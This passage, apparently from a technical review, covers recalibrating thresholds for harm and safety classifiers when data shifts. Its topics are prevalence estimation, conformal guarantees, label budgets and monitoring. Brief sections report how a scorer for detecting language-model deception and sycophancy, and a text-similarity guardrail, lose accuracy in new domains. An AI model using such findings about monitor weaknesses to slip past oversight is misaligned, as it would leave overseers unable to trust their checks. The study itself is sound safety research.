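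Lipton and colleagues also use the scorer to test whether prevalence has changed. Under label shift, prevalence has changed if and only if the distribution of the scorer's predictions has changed. On images of handwritten digits, comparing predictions detected changes better than comparing the images directly. The test assumes label shift, so a positive result doesn't show that prevalence changed rather than something else.

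Epidemiologists used a version of this idea in 1966, before it had its current name. Lipton and colleagues learned of that work after submitting their paper. Moreo identifies the idea with "adjusted classify and count", which Forman described in 2008.

### Using every score

Black box shift estimation treats a score just above the threshold like a score of 0.99. An alternative that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 uses every score. It starts from the source prevalence π_P, corrects all the target scores for the current estimate of prevalence, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. With *m* target scores *s_i*, one round is

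$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i\,\pi/\pi_P}{s_i\,\pi/\pi_P+(1-s_i)(1-\pi)/(1-\pi_P)}$$

In the example with threatening texts, 18% of the target texts score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. Starting from 50%, the successive estimates of the base rate are 24.4%, 16.2%, 13.2% and 11.7%, and they approach 10%. The first estimate, 24.4%, is correct under covariate shift, where the old scores are still right. The later rounds, which lower the estimate towards 10%, assume label shift.

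Each round moves towards the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely, so this is a maximum likelihood method. As Garg and colleagues (2020) explain, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(s_i\,w_1+(1-s_i)\,w_0\big)$$

where *w*₁ = π/π_P and *w*₀ = (1 − π)/(1 − π_P) are the same weights as before. The function is concave, so other optimisation methods can find the same answer.

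The formula treats *s_i* as the true probability of harm in the source, so the scorer has to be calibrated there. Suppose an overconfident scorer gives threatening texts 0.99 instead of 0.9, and other texts 0.01 instead of 0.1. The method then estimates 17% instead of 10%. Black box shift estimation still gives 10% because it uses measured error rates, not the probabilities.

Garg and colleagues (2020) show that black box shift estimation and maximum likelihood both estimate the mixture of harmful and harmless source texts that best reproduces the scorer's outputs on the target. Black box shift estimation compares only the share of texts in each predicted class, while maximum likelihood compares the whole distribution of scores. If the scorer is calibrated with the confusion matrix, which gives all flagged texts one probability and all other texts another, maximum likelihood performs about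 as well as black box shift estimation.

The advantage of maximum likelihood therefore comes from finer calibration. In experiments on synthetic data and images, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. These results used a version of temperature scaling with an added constant for each class. Without recalibration, the ranking reverses, and maximum likelihood does worse than black box shift estimation on ordinary neural networks. (Label shift also helps an operator who has some target labels, since Sun and colleagues prove that adapting a calibrated source scorer takes far fewer of them than recalibrating from scratch.)

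### Testing both assumptions

Moreo compared many label-free methods under both kinds of shift. For label shift, he varied the prevalence in ten tabular datasets and tested four kinds of classifier. Of sixteen calibration methods, maximum likelihood with extra recalibration had the best average rank, 5.5, compared with 9.8 for Platt scaling, which was fitted to source data without correcting for the shift. On one dataset where about 2% of examples were positive, maximum likelihood reduced a squared version of the calibration error from 0.140 to 0.010 for a logistic regression.

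The same experiments show that the method can do badly when the scorer is poor. Naive Bayes classifiers tend to be badly calibrated, and on a yeast dataset one had a squared error of 0.118 with Platt scaling and 0.351 with maximum likelihood. Recalibrating the classifier first with temperature scaling and class constants made no difference.

To study covariate shift, Moreo trained sentiment classifiers on film or business reviews and gradually replaced the test reviews with reviews from another site. Half the reviews in every dataset were positive, so the true prevalence stayed constant. Three methods built for label shift estimated it less accurately than counting the positive predictions did, because they treated a change in the texts as a change in prevalence. Averaging calibrated probabilities, which suits covariate shift, worked better.

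Correcting the probabilities themselves was harder. Two of the calibration methods Moreo tested were designed for covariate shift, but neither beat plain Platt scaling overall. Both did beat it when the classifier moved from business reviews to film reviews, the largest change of subject. When the shift is mild, a method designed for that kind of shift can therefore do worse than one that doesn't adjust for it.

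### Toxicity on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube

Wu and Resnick (2024) compare the two assumptions on toxic comments in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. They first calibrate the scorer on a base dataset by having people label a small sample. The sample can include extra comments from rare score ranges, because it is used to estimate a calibration curve, the share of toxic comments at each score. They then combine the curve with the scores of the whole base dataset to get the joint distribution of scores and labels there. Uneven sampling distorts the score distributions of toxic and harmless comments in the labelled sample, so these shouldn't be read directly from it.

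The second phase extrapolates to new, unlabelled text by assuming that some relationship between scores and labels stays the same. One option is to assume a stable calibration curve and estimate prevalence by averaging the calibrated probabilities of the new texts. The other is to assume that toxic and harmless texts each keep their score distribution, as under label shift, and fit a mixture model to find the prevalence at which the two distributions combined best match the new scores.

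Wu and Resnick tested both options on simulated data for which they knew the answer. They used a strong classifier, which separates the classes well, and a weak one.

| What really stays the same | Classifier | True prevalence, old → new | Estimate, stable curve | Estimate, stable distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | strong | 20% → 60% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Score distributions | weak | 20% → 60% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
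| Calibration curve | strong | 23% → 60% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | weak | 31% → 33% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gives a nearly perfect estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it is off by 36 to 65 percentage points, and the strong classifier by 3 to 7. Wrongly assuming a stable curve underestimates any change in prevalence, because a curve that runs only from 20% to 60% can never give an estimate outside that range. Wrongly assuming stable distributions overestimates the change, because when the classifier is weak, only a large change in prevalence can explain even a small change in scores.

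Wu and Resnick's real data were comments on news stories from 2022, scored with Perspective. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments from August 2021 for each platform. Five workers labelled each comment, and the majority label was used. For each story, Wu and Resnick sampled the same number of comments from each platform, so that a controversial story could not count more heavily on one platform than on another. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. Treating Perspective's scores as probabilities without calibration gave much higher estimates on all three platforms.

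In May 2022, Perspective changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a second calibration curve by comparing the new version's scores with the existing labels. When they assumed a stable calibration curve, their estimates rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X at the changeover. When they assumed stable distributions instead, the estimates dropped sharply on all three platforms.

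Commenters probably didn't become permanently more polite in the week Google's software changed, so Wu and Resnick conclude that the stable curve suits this task better. This fits the view that toxicity is a case of covariate shift, although covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee a stable curve.

Nobody labelled the 2022 comments, so the evidence for the stable curve is that its estimates change smoothly. This is weak evidence, because the method damps every change and would have made a real fall in toxicity look small too. The sharp drop is stronger evidence against the assumption of stable score distributions. If those distributions had been stable and well estimated, both versions of Perspective should have given about the same prevalence.

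The curve also differed between platforms, although it held over time. A comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter/X, so a curve from one platform would have been wrong on another. For late 2022, the estimates showed Twitter/X as more toxic than Reddit if the curve was assumed to be stable, but less toxic if the distributions were. Sampling error was small compared with the effect of this choice.

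Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions without new labels by running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. This is sensible, but the damping makes the estimates more likely to agree when the curve is assumed to be stable, and both classifiers can make the same mistake.

### Reweighting a precision guarantee

A correct estimate of prevalence doesn't ensure that a filter will work at the new prevalence. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that act only when a score is high enough and otherwise abstain. They use a labelled sample to certify, with high confidence, that the system is right in at least a chosen share of the cases it acts on, usually 90%. Their main test of shifting data uses CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant can't handle.

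Such out-of-scope requests made up about 6% of the original pool. When Priye and colleagues raised their share to 30%, a threshold certified on the old mix no longer met the target. They tried two repairs that use no new labels. The first resampled the old labelled data to match the new mix exactly, and the second estimated the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old requests from new ones. Coverage is the share of requests on which the system acts.

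| | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold | 75.3% | not reported |
| Exact reweighting | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated reweighting | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Exact reweighting restores the precision, but the system then declines to act on more than half of the requests. It also requires knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests, which an operator with only unlabelled text wouldn't know. Reweighting with an estimated share is more realistic, and it recovers most of the lost precision but falls short of 90%. The test used requests to an assistant rather than harmful texts, so the size of the effect may differ for a safety filter.

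Priye and colleagues then kept the requests the same but turned some confident correct answers into errors. Because the distribution of requests had not changed, every estimated weight should be 1 and reweighting would change nothing. Reweighting would also change nothing for a harm filter after a change of content policy. When they turned 5% of these answers into errors, only new labels could restore the precision, and the system then acted on about half of the requests. At 10%, they could not certify any threshold. Even a monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic detected a change of 2.5% within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

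### Moving a threshold without labels

One limited guarantee needs no assumption about the shift. If an operator sets the threshold so that a share *f* of the new traffic exceeds it, then however the texts have changed,

$$\text{FPR} \leq \frac{f}{1-\pi}$$

because the false alarms can't outnumber the flags. If 2% of texts are harmful and the filter flags 5%, the false positive rate is at most 5.1%. It is at least 3.1%, the value if the filter catches every harmful text. Where harm is rare, then, unlabelled traffic is enough to keep false alarms within a budget. But the true positive rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

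Other methods try to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new domain. Garg and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence, which uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of source texts below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of target texts below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate on the target domain. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 10% of source texts, the threshold is set so that 10% of source texts fall below it. If 25% of target texts fall below that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

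Across image and text datasets, including degraded photographs and groups absent from the training data, the method's predictions of classifier accuracy were 2 to 4 times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues (2022) stress that their impossibility result still applies, so the method must fail on some shifts. Errors that the classifier makes with high confidence don't lower the predicted accuracy. When Moreo adapted the method to recalibrate classifiers under label shift, it ranked second to last of the sixteen methods he tested. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a filter detects a rare harm, since a filter that flags nothing is 98% accurate when 2% of the texts are harmful.

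A more ambitious approach changes the features the scores depend on. *Leveraging Shared Feature Representation in Cross-Domain Alignment of Decision Thresholds* (Gal, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled patient records from a new hospital population to learn features shared by the new population and the original one. These features are meant to let one threshold work for both populations, and the paper reports better-aligned thresholds on several clinical tasks. The approach would face the same limit in content moderation, because giving the texts of two forums similar features doesn't make the forums' rules similar.

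The most direct evidence on alignment scorers is discouraging. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Jev, that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question about a text. They used it to detect ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Its ECE was only 4.7% when pooled over the benchmarks, but the median within single benchmarks was 16.8%, compared with about 7.4% from sampling noise alone. Jev usually ranked the items well, but its average probability typically differed from a benchmark's true rate of misbehaviour by 12.5 percentage points.

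Applying the maximum likelihood method of Saerens and colleagues, which appears suited to correcting this error, lowered the median F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Guo and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is not a single change in prevalence that could be estimated from the scores. Differences in what the labels mean probably contribute. In one sycophancy benchmark, for example, the official label records whether the answer was correct, not whether the model gave in to the user. Choosing a new threshold for each benchmark with just ten labelled items raised the median F1 score to 0.793.

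## How many new labels does a trustworthy threshold need?

Ten labelled items per benchmark were enough to improve Jev's decisions because a new threshold is a single number. An operator who also wants to know how often the filter will be wrong needs hundreds or thousands of them.

### What each repair assumes

An operator with labels from the target domain can choose among four repairs, listed here from cheapest to dearest.

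| Repair | What the labels determine | Assumption about the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | One number | Harmful texts still tend to score above harmless ones |
| Platt scaling | A slope *a* and an intercept *b* | The log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the score |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | The rate of harm never falls as the score rises |
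| Retraining | The scorer's own weights | None |

For a score *s* between 0 and 1, Platt scaling gives the probability

$$p = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

With *b* = 0, this is temperature scaling, with *T* = 1/*a*. With *a* = 1, it shifts the log-odds of every score by the same amount, as the prior-odds correction does. Isotonic regression has no fixed shape, so it can fit an irregular curve, but it needs more labels to do so reliably. Only retraining can improve a bad ranking of texts.

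Öhman and Koufakou (2026) compared these repairs in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, using classifiers for five emotions. They trained one set each on Reddit comments, film subtitles and social media posts, then applied each set to the other two sources. Without repair, Brier scores were on average 0.112 worse than those of classifiers trained on the target source. Fitting an intercept, which is a single parameter, removed most of this gap, reducing it to 0.031. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.029 and isotonic regression to 0.023.

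A new threshold helped in some transfers and not in others. On social media posts, the subtitle classifiers had an average F1 of 0.02 at their original thresholds and 0.56 with thresholds chosen on 115 labelled posts. Classifiers trained on 2,763 such posts reached 0.70. On Reddit comments, the subtitle classifiers' F1 was 0.17 even with new thresholds, compared with 0.57 for classifiers trained on Reddit. The ranking of texts can also differ between training sources. "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise with a model component trained on subtitles but near the 5th with one trained on social media posts, a difference that no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores could remove.

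About 50 random labels were nearly enough to recalibrate scores on subtitles. Reddit comments needed more because some emotions are rare there. If an emotion occurs in 2% of texts, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it. When Öhman and Koufakou made sure that the sample included texts with and without the emotion, 25 labels worked nearly as well as the full set.

Afrin and Shihab used even fewer labels for their language models that grade answers. A temperature fitted on 16 labels from the target domain made the Brier score worse in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for a Platt map fitted on another domain. Platt scaling on the same 16 labels did slightly worse than the temperature, which suggests that so few labels are enough to fit only one parameter. The 16 labels were enough to show that the graders were overconfident, but not to make their scores informative.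 The temperature lowered the mean Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is barely better than the 0.25 that a grader would get by always answering 0.5.

The same maps can turn a reward model's scores into probabilities, but Roitman points out that the labels must be absolute judgements of quality, which are harder to collect than preferences. The maps also go out of date as the policy changes during training.

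### Counting false alarms

Measuring the false positive rate *p* of an existing threshold to within a margin *h*, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

harmless texts. For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is about 1,500.

A filter that raises no false alarms in a sample may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms among *n* harmless texts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 texts, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so finding no false alarms gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. With 50 texts, the limit at the same confidence is about 6%.

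Setting a new threshold involves the same uncertainty. With a 1% false positive budget and 200 harmless texts, the threshold falls at about the second-highest score, so one or two unusual texts determine it. If the threshold is exactly the second-highest score, the true false positive rate has a 95% range of 0.1% to 2.8%.

An operator can allow for this by choosing a stricter threshold than the sample alone suggests. The Neyman–Pearson rule lets at most *j* of the *n* harmless texts score above the threshold, where *j* is the largest number for which

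$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i} \leq \delta$$

The true false positive rate then exceeds the budget *α* with probability at most *δ*. For a 1% budget and 95% confidence, the rule gives these limits:

| Harmless texts | Allowed above the threshold | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | No usable threshold | |
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

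To be confident of staying within the allowed false alarm rate, the operator gives up more than half of it with 1,000 texts but only a sixth with 10,000. *VoteAlign* (2026), which applies the rule to a detector of manipulated images, notes that calibrating on source data gives a guarantee only for the source domain.

Simpler bounds allow more for sampling error. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the same sampling-error term as Luo and colleagues' bound. For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, that term is 4.3 percentage points, which is too large for a 1% budget.

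Setting a threshold for a very low false positive rate requires a very large sample. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) converts the scores of security classifiers into false positive rates, so that a score keeps its meaning when developers retrain the model. On one test split, the relative error was at most 2.3% for rates between 10% and 0.1%, and 7.2% at a rate of 0.01%. By simple counting, a relative standard error of about 7% requires 200 false positives, which takes two million harmless samples at a rate of 0.01%. The method assumes that harmless traffic changes more slowly than attacks, which is plausible for computer security but less so for a chatbot that gains a new group of users.

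### Finding the harm that the filter misses

Only harmful texts count towards a true positive rate, and they are usually scarce. Measuring a rate of 90% to within five points takes about 140 harmful texts. Finding that many requires labeling about 7,000 random texts if 2% of texts are harmful, and about 28,000 if 0.5% are.

Sampling by score can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 2,000 of a forum's 100,000 texts are harmful, and a filter flags 5,000 texts and catches 1,800 of the harmful ones. Of the 200 it misses, 195 are among the 5,000 texts just below the threshold and 5 are among the other 90,000. A random sample of 1,500 texts would contain about 30 harmful ones and estimate the true positive rate with a standard error of 5.5 points. An operator could instead label 500 texts from each of these three score bands and weight each label by the number of texts it represents. This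 would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points. A random sample would have to be five times as large to match that.

That gain depends on the lowest band containing almost no harm, and 500 labels can't confirm that it does. Even if none of the labeled texts is harmful, the rate in that band could still be 0.6%. At that rate, the band would contain 540 harmful texts, and the true positive rate would be 71% instead of 90%. This is a particular concern in a new domain, where new kinds of harm may get low scores.

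Reviewing only flagged texts takes even less work, but it measures precision alone. All the harmful texts found this way scored above the old threshold, so an operator who used them to set a new threshold would conclude that the old one missed no harmful texts.

### A guarantee for the next text

Conformal calibration uses this kind of counting to give a guarantee about the next text. It assumes that the labelled texts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. For a false alarm limit, it works as follows.

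1. Score *n* harmless texts from the domain where the filter will run.
2. Consider one more harmless text. By exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking.
3. The chance that it scores above the *k*-th highest of the original scores is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), if there are no ties.
4. Choose the largest *k* for which this is no more than the budget, and put the threshold at that score.

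A 1% limit on the false positive rate requires only 99 harmless texts, compared with 299 under the Neyman–Pearson rule, because the guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn. With 200 texts, about 40% of samples would give a threshold whose actual false positive rate is above 1%.

The same methods can guarantee that a filter catches harm. With 29 randomly chosen harmful texts, a threshold just below their lowest score catches at least 90% of harmful texts, with 95% confidence. If 2% of texts are harmful, finding 29 means labelling about 1,450 random texts. Such a threshold may flag a great deal of harmless text, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much. Han and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed to get close to the best threshold grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the allowed error in the threshold, so halving the error takes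 four times as many labels.

None of these guarantees holds on its own when the domain changes. The text-similarity guardrail in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies, which would bound its false alarm rate at about 1.5% if new replies came from the same source. On new tasks the rate was far higher for both models. For the model with the lower rate, the stricter threshold had also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

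#### Weighted versions

As Han and colleagues recount, Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift in 2019, and Podkopaev and Ramdas to label shift in 2021. Under covariate shift, each source text *x_i* gets a weight *w*(*x_i*), which says how much more common such texts are in the target domain than in the source. For a new text *x*, its share of the total weight is

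$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_j w(x_j)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The threshold is the lowest score *t* for which the source texts scoring at or below *t* carry at least 1 − *α* of the weight. If no score qualifies, because the source contained hardly any text like *x*, the filter can't flag *x* within the guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that the weights are known, but in practice someone has to estimate them from unlabelled text. Afrin and Shihab tried such weights for Platt scaling, and they worked in an artificial test where the source and target overlapped. Between their real domains, a classifier could usually tell source questions from target questions perfectly, so no source text could substitute for a target text. Weighted and unweighted Platt scaling had the same mean Brier score, 0.362.

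Under label shift, the weights are the class weights from black box shift estimation. They are needed only when a guarantee covers harmful and harmless texts together, so a threshold set on harmless texts alone does not need them.

### Thresholds with room to spare

A threshold can also keep working in a new domain because its operator set it more strictly than necessary. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. It flags summary sentences that the source doesn't support and shows clinicians important source sentences that the summary probably left out. They tested it on five kinds of document, from chest X-ray reports to long discharge records.

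For unsupported sentences, the system uses conformal risk control, which replaces the false alarm rate with any bounded measure of loss. The loss for a document is 1 if an unsupported sentence escapes the flags and 0 otherwise. With *n* labelled documents and an average loss of *R̂*(*λ*) at threshold *λ*, the system flags as little as it can while satisfying

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

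With 350 documents and a limit of 15%, at most 51 documents may contain an unsupported sentence that the system fails to flag.

For omissions, the limit is again 15%, and it applies to the average share of a document's missing information that the system fails to show. The system tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order and keeps only those that meet the limit with 95% confidence. Meeting that standard requires at least 19 documents. Bedi and colleagues applied the omission thresholds from each kind of document to each of the others. In 19 of the 20 transfers, the average share missed stayed within 15%, and in the other it was 15.5%.

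These transfers went well, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. On their own kind of document, the thresholds had losses of only 2.1% to 10.3%, which left enough margin to absorb most of the shift. The thresholds for unsupported sentences had less margin on some kinds of document. On the discharge records, the loss for a threshold set on short documents rose to 17.5% on long ones.

The margin gives clinicians more to read. On three of the five kinds of document, the system showed them 62% to 72% of all source sentences. In a harm filter, a margin means catching fewer harmful texts. In the earlier example, scores are normally distributed, with harmless texts centred on 0 and harmful ones on 3. To keep the false positive rate within 1% even if all scores rise by half a standard deviation, an operator has to set a threshold that gives a rate of about 0.24% in the source domain. That lowers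 the true positive rate there from 75% to 57%, and a larger shift would still push the false positive rate above 1%.

### Calibrating on many domains at once

Labels from several old domains can sometimes replace labels from the new one. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), Yu, Bates and colleagues fit a separate temperature in each labelled domain, then train a linear regression to predict the temperature from the features the model computes for an input. Each new input gets its own temperature, and nobody has to identify its domain.

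One experiment used microscope images of cells, with four domains for calibration and 14 others for testing. One model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the new domains was 26.2% without calibration, 13.8% with a single temperature fitted on the pooled data and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. On distorted photographs, predicted temperatures reduced ECE much less, from 5.7% with the single temperature to 4.6%. The method should work when the new domain resembles one of the calibration domains or a mixture of them, but a forum with its own slang and rules may not resemble any of them.

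This method can give different temperatures to texts with similar scores, which a single map would have to treat alike. Friendly swearing and insults that both score 0.7 could get different probabilities of harm if the model's features distinguish them. But a temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so the swearing would still get a probability above 0.5 even if it is harmless 60% of the time.

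Afrin and Shihab tested a simpler version on text, fitting one temperature on all domains except the target. This improved the Brier score by 0.163 on average, almost as much as the 0.171 from 16 target labels. But it made the score worse in 17% of transfers, nearly twice as often as the target labels did. Labels from other domains are therefore a reasonable starting point, and a handful from the target makes a worse score less likely.

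### Labels from language models

A language model can label thousands of texts for a few dollars, but its labels may differ systematically from the raters'. Yue's labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 contain too many false alarms on comments with the word "you". A threshold fitted to them would be wrong by the raters' standard, even though it would look right by Haiku's.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose a filter's threshold is set to flag 1% of 1,000 texts that a language model has labelled harmless. If ten of those texts are actually harmful and get the highest scores, they make up the entire 1%. The threshold then lies above the scores of nearly all the harmless texts, and the filter misses far more harmful text than it needs to.

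Labelling errors matter most when the scorer makes the same ones. *CARE* used GPT-5 for the labels and GPT-5-mini for the scores, then added artificial errors to the labels for unsupported sentences. On notes from doctors' conversations with patients, the loss stayed within the 15% limit even when the labels missed 20% of the unsupported sentences at random. When the added errors matched the scorer's own mistakes, the loss rose to 16–17% on two kinds of document and to 27% on the discharge records. An unsupported sentence that both models accept is never counted as an error during calibration, so the threshold looks safer than it is.

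Even human labelers can disagree about what counts as an error. On 15 of the conversation notes, the omission loss was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's.

#### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A small random sample of human labels can remove the average error from a large set of machine labels. Let *m_i* be the machine's label for text *i* and *y_i* the human one. With *N* machine labels and *n* human labels, the estimated prevalence is

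$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - m_i)$$

This estimate is unbiased even when the machine labels are poor, but poor labels can make it noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone. Haiku's flag rate and its Cohen's kappa of 0.25 imply that it disagrees with the raters on about a fifth of Yue's news comments. With 1,000 human labels, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, versus 0.8 from the human labels alone. The PPI++ method avoids this extra noise by multiplying the machine labels by a weight estimated from the data. Even with the best weight, adding Haiku's flags would improve precision only as much as adding about 10% more human labels.

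Yue's own method, Threadsafe, gets more from the same budget by choosing which comments people label. It starts with a pilot sample and trains a model to predict the human labels from machine scores and a comment's place in the conversation. It then picks comments in four waves, favouring those that affect the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict. At least a tenth of each wave is chosen at random, so a wrong prediction can't completely exclude a group of comments from selection.

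In simulated audits of how toxicity varies within conversations, Threadsafe's intervals contained the true value as often as they should with 250 or more labels. PPI++'s intervals contained it in as few as 55% of audits in some settings. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals were 0.75 times as wide as those of another method that used the same predictions. The other method would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match that width. Yue didn't apply the method to thresholds, but a true positive rate is the number of harmful texts caught divided by the total number of harmful texts, and the same sampling could estimate both numbers.

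Correcting for a labeller's overall error rates is not a safe substitute. Haiku's labels show a false rise in toxicity of 0.93 percentage points per level of reply. The standard correction increases this to 2.02 points because it assumes that errors are equally common at every level.

### Monitoring

A threshold that works today needs checking in each domain separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled figure. The operator can track the share of texts flagged and the highest scores without new labels. With 10,000 texts a day, a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 6% is detectable within a day, but the operator has to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged texts to find out whether harm or false alarms caused it.

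Small changes in the error rates take much longer to detect. The table shows how long a team must collect labels before a single test, with a 5% chance of a false warning, has an 80% chance of detecting the change. It assumes that 2% of texts are harmful and that the team labels 100 random texts a week.

| Change | Labels that count | Random texts labelled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 1% to 2% | 790 harmless | 810 | 8 weeks |
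| False positive rate, 1% to 1.5% | 2,830 harmless | 2,890 | 29 weeks |
| True positive rate, 90% to 80% | 69 harmful | 3,450 | 34 weeks |
| True positive rate, 90% to 85% | 252 harmful | 12,600 | 2.4 years |

Testing every week raises the chance of a false warning, so a team that does this needs a stricter test and more labels. Sampling texts by score can shorten the wait, particularly for missed harm, if the earlier assumption about low-scoring texts holds.

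Deciding in advance what happens when a check fails also helps. Roitman describes a proposal by Chen and Li for "probability contracts" between the team that maintains a scorer and the teams that use it. A contract specifies the kind of text it covers, a calibration measure and tolerance (such as an ECE of at most 5%), how often to check it, and a fallback, such as sending every decision to a slower model. Checking a 5% tolerance requires a large sample, because ECE computed on a few dozen texts can exceed 5% by chance.

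Test data from the new domain must also be separate from the texts used to set the threshold. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* reports that thresholds refitted on target data stayed within the false positive limit in every configuration, while transferred thresholds exceeded it in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for another. But the refitted thresholds were tested on the same harmless examples used to set them, and the quantile rule almost guarantees that they meet the limit on those examples.

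Showing that an old recalibration map fails in a new domain can take far more labels than fitting a new one. Afrin and Shihab built a test that rejects a map only when the labels show that its calibration error in the new domain exceeds 10%. In simulations where nearly every map had an error above 10%, the test rejected none of the maps with 128 labels and 13% of them with 1,024. They recommend using a small set of labels to fit a new temperature instead, for which 16 labels were already useful.
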